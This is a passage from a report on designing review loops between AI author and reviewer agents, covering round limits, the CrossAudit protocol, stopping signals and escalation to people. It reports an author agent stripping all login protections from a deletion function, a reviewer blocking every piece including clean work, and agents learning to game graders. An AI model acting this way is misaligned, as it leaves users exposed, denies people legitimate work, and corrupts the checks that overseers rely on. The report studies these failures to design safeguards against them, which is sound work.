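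Some evidence supports a limit of about three rounds. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which older models wrote cloud configuration files and repaired them using error reports from checking programs. The average share of security checks passed was 73.2% at first, 83.1% after three repairs, 83.4% after four and 82.6% after five. Runs that passed everything stopped early, so the later averages cover fewer and probably harder cases. The exact peak is therefore uncertain, but most of the gain had come by the third repair.

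Published limits range from two rounds in the MARS prompt to five per discussion in *Adversarial Review*. Limiting the rounds per discussion doesn't limit how many versions the agents discuss, so a protocol also needs a limit on revisions.

### CrossAudit as a state machine

*CrossAudit*, which Dong and Chen published in August 2026, is a protocol for supervising agents that do scientific research. The author agent submits its work in pieces, and a reviewer agent from a different vendor checks each piece against a rulebook written by a person, the human principal. Each piece is always in one of four states:

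| State | How the work gets there | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The author submits or revises it | It passes, or becomes blocked or escalated |
| Blocked | A script finds a hard failure, or the reviewer cites a blocking rule | The author revises it, or the principal disputes the finding |
| Passed | No blocking finding remains | The next piece may proceed |
| Escalated | A block survives the last round, or the reviewer's report is invalid | A person decides |

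The default limit is three rounds. Findings have only two severities: blockers, which stop the work, and advisory findings, which go on record for a person to read later. Dong and Chen reason that agents would start negotiating over severity if there were more levels. The reviewer must cite a blocking rule to block, and a report that cites no rules goes to a person. No model can overrule a script's hard failure.

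A disputed finding returns to the reviewer once. The reviewer either withdraws the finding and records a reason, or upholds it. If the reviewer upholds it at the round limit, the case goes to a person. An objection to the rule itself has to wait, because the principal can change rules only between audit cycles.

Only the human principal may supply the grounds for a dispute. The reviewer normally sees the submitted work but not the author agent's prompts or reasoning, so that the author agent can't influence the review. Letting it argue against its own audit would restore that influence. Dong and Chen acknowledge that the closest evidence is about models agreeing with people, not with other agents.

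The drawback of this safeguard is that if the reviewer mistakenly blocks correct work in the first round and the principal doesn't notice, the author can only revise. The principal is outside the ordinary loop and is interrupted only by escalations. Dong and Chen themselves warn that silently obeying a mistaken blocker does as much harm as missing a defect. A compromise would be to let the author submit a test name or a line of code for a harness to check, and leave any wider argument to the principal.

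Dong's computational-chemistry project ran a variant of the protocol with a Claude-based author and an OpenAI reviewer. By 3 August it had completed 21 audit cycles, which raised 23 distinct findings. Twenty were confirmed closed, meaning the author submitted a fix naming the finding and a later audit accepted it. The typical finding took one cycle to close, and the slowest took seven.

The deployment had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these problems the project would have caught anyway. A closed finding also shows only that the reviewer was satisfied, and the objection may still have been wrong or the edit unnecessary.

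### Why the loop must end

Suppose a protocol has three rules:

1. Each objection can return to the reviewer only once.
2. There are at most *N* rounds.
3. No new round opens unless the work has changed.

If the reviewer raises *n*₁ objections in round 1, *n*₂ in round 2 and so on, it rereads at most *n*₁ objections in round 1 and *n*₂ in round 2. There are at most *N* reviews, with a revision between each pair. The total number of steps is therefore at most

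*N* + (*N* − 1) + (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₙ), where the last term in the bracket is for round *N*.

Three rounds with five objections each take 3 reviews, 2 revisions and 15 rereadings, for a total of 20 steps. After that, either no blocking objections remain or the work goes to a person.

This argument assumes that the list of objections closes when the review arrives. If the reviewer may instead add objections at any time, each new one may return once without breaking rule 1. Then *n*₁ has no upper limit and round 1 may never finish, in which case the limit on rounds never takes effect.

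The protocol can avoid this by letting the reviewer add objections only at the start of a round, though the loop may then end only because it reaches the limit. *FilingLoop* (2026), a system for reviewing corporate disclosures, works this way. Its reviewer may raise new concerns after each revision, for at most three exchanges, and some concerns can remain unresolved when the run is complete. Without rule 2, such a loop could run forever, even if every round made a real change and the reviewer never repeated an objection.

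Rule 3 stops a reviewer from rereading the same version until it finds something to reject. The documentation for *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, a small open project, describes a similar rule that allows at most one request for fixes per saved version. Without rule 3, the loop would still end if every review counted towards the limit. A pointless edit is enough to satisfy rule 3, as the refactoring agents showed, so the rule should require the change to address an open objection.

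The harness also needs time limits, because one hung step would stall the whole dispute. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's internal system, which gives most reviewer agents five minutes each and the whole group 25 minutes.

### Two runs that went wrong

Contrast Security, a software-security company, described two small experiments that show how a loop can reach its limit in a bad state. Each was a single run reported on the company's blog, so they don't show how common such failures are.

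In Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* (July 2026), an author agent built a secure way for users to change their email address. A user had to enter a password and then confirm the change through a message to the old address. But the agent left in place an existing update function that still changed the address immediately.

The security reviewer caught the bypass in the first round. The author then made the function reject any request that contained an email address, which broke programs that routinely sent back the whole user record. Fixing that breakage brought the bypass back, and four reviewers raised it again. The run ended after three rounds and about half an hour, with the bypass still present and 37 findings, seven of them blocking.

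The reviewers agreed about the flaw but asked the author to "reject", "strip" or "ignore" the email field. Rejecting it returns an error, while stripping or ignoring it accepts the rest of the update. Contrast Security blames the failure on these conflicting words and on the need to keep two functions consistent. A shared test might have helped if it sent a full user record with a new email address and checked that the address stayed the same while the other fields changed. The reviewers would first have had to agree that the request should succeed.

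Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a run in which the author agent removed security protections after an extra round of review. The task was to build an administrative function that deletes database records. The first version let anyone on the network use it. After the security reviewers objected, the author added a login check and a test for administrator rights, which satisfied five of the six reviewers. The sixth, whose job was to flag anything beyond the specification, marked the login check as a high-severity problem because the specification didn't mention it. The author then removed all the protections.

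All the findings had reached the author in one list, with no rule for conflicts between them. Contrast Security recommends that product reviewers never be able to make an author remove a security control, and that a person decide any conflict that two or three rounds don't settle. It also recommends reviewing the specification before anyone writes code, which could have settled whether the function needed a login.

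A saved test could also have prevented the damage. If the harness had added the test "refuse a deletion request from someone who isn't logged in" when the author built the check, the final edit would have failed it. The loop should also end with a check so that no edit goes uninspected.

Contrast Security reports more encouraging results from its other experiments. For some types of flaw, one round of review usually led to a thorough fix, and two rounds were enough for the remaining cases.

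### Stopping signals

A harness can often detect a stuck loop before it reaches the limit:

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same objection appears in two rounds running | Deadlock | The reviewer may have overlooked a fix |
| The number of blocking objections doesn't fall | No progress | Several reviewers may be reporting one defect |
| Two versions have nearly the same text | Nothing left to change, or a stuck author | A one-line edit can matter a great deal |
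| An earlier version or test result returns | Oscillation | Undoing a bad edit may be correct |

Contrast Security recommends the first two. In the email run, blocking findings rose from one to seven after the first revision, so a rule requiring the number to fall would have triggered escalation to a person before the third round. The rule probably wouldn't have helped in the deletion run, because most reviewers were satisfied just before the author removed the login check.

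The rule can also stop a loop too soon. The first seven cycles of the *CrossAudit* deployment produced 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 findings. If the same rule had applied to all findings, it would have stopped the loop at the second 1, one cycle before the clean result.

Counting objections also depends on the reviewer's memory. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, now about a year old, on 2,269 review tasks from real multi-round pull requests. The models often lost track of what had happened. Already fixed defects raised as new made up 32.5% of the false alarms, and open defects that the models had forgotten made up 25.1% of the missed defects. A repeated objection may therefore be out of date, and a falling count may mean only that the reviewer has forgotten something. The harness should give each objection a permanent number, link it to a test where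 possible, and merge duplicates before counting.

Text similarity between revisions is better for saving tokens than for judging disputes. Shrivastava's rule stopped when two successive revisions had barely changed the answer's meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the text. It used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which handles telescope proposals, stopped its loop when text similarity exceeded 0.90 and the review score changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. It used both signals because either could look stable by chance. In code, though, deleting one login check leaves the text almost unchanged, and a deadlocked author may keep submitting the same version.

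Oscillation is easier to detect exactly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent program that computes a short fingerprint of each action and compares it with the last 20. Its developers added this check after step limits failed to catch agents that repeatedly tried to read a missing file. A review harness could fingerprint and compare each version of the work and its test results in the same way.

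Stopping at the first reversal would be too strict. In the study by Agyekum and Santos, of the security checks that passed and then failed, 36.6% later passed again, usually after the next repair. They also report that checks flipped back and forth in 28.5% of runs, but that a passing check later failed in only 13.8% of runs. These two figures are hard to reconcile, since every back-and-forth flip includes a passing check that later fails.

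### When time runs out

The protocol has to do something with the work when the limit arrives:

| Default | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | The original works and the revision hasn't proved better | A real defect remains |
| Accept the revision | It passes every check and only optional objections remain | The checks may miss new damage |
| Block the work | A serious objection is still open | Good work waits for a person |

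"The original" should mean the last version that passed the checks, which may not be the author's first draft. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that uses this default when agents revise prompts. After three failed attempts, the system restores the last version known to work. Its developers also warn that an author that remembers every rejection can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, so even a third attempt that passes needs an independent check.

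In the deletion run, this default would have kept the version with the login check, if tests had shown that version was good. Accepting the latest revision would have released a deletion function with no login check. Blocking would also have been safe, since no one was using the function yet.

The email run is harder because the only version that closed the bypass also broke other programs, and the existing function had allowed immediate changes before the work began. Blocking the new feature would have avoided a false claim that email changes were secure, but it wouldn't have protected users. The loop needed to stop, and the case also needed to go to a person quickly.

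A reasonable rule is to block if a confirmed security or data-loss objection is open, and otherwise to keep the last version that passed. The harness should accept a revision automatically only if it meets the keep-or-replace conditions. It should always list the unresolved objections, so that nobody mistakes an expired limit for approval.

### Human time

Escalation saves time only if it is rare. In an exploratory trial by Dong and Chen, a GPT-5.1 reviewer blocked all 30 pieces of synthetic research, including the ten without planted defects. Every piece would have gone to a person, even though the reviewer had to cite a rule each time. A Claude reviewer blocked none of the ten pieces without planted defects. The deployment's records don't show how much human time it used.

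In 30 days, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes an average of 2.7 times each, and people used the emergency override on 288 of them (0.6%). At 15 minutes each, human decisions on those 288 changes would take 72 hours, compared with about 12,000 hours for all 48,095. But overrides aren't the same as escalations, because the system leans towards approval and people also use the override for urgent fixes.

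Cloudflare's developers can also close a finding by replying "won't fix". If they write "I disagree", the reviewing system reads their reasons and either closes the finding or argues back. The "won't fix" option suits people who are responsible for the code, but an author agent could use it to dismiss any valid objection without giving a reason. The agent should have to supply evidence or leave the objection open.

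Price alone would favour more rounds before calling a person. A Cloudflare review costs $1.19 on average, about 6% of the $20 assumed earlier for an engineer's ruling. Ignoring the author's costs, another review saves money on average if it has more than a 6% chance of settling the dispute. This calculation excludes the damage another edit can do, which was the main problem in the deletion run. Another round is also unlikely to help if neither side has new evidence.

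*ARIS* (2026), a system for automated research, requires its author agent to try at least two different remedies before it marks an issue as unresolved. This rule seems sensible for a defect the harness has confirmed, but it would force the agent to make two needless edits in response to a mistaken objection before anyone could help.

The person should receive the exact question in dispute, the last good version, the proposed revision and the test results, not the whole conversation. If nobody answers, the work should stay in its default state. Adding the ruling to the specification or rulebook can also prevent later disputes. Many of the GPT-5.1 reviewer's blocks came from a rule that every number must have a source, which it applied more literally than the rule's author intended. Dong and Chen narrowed the rule in response.
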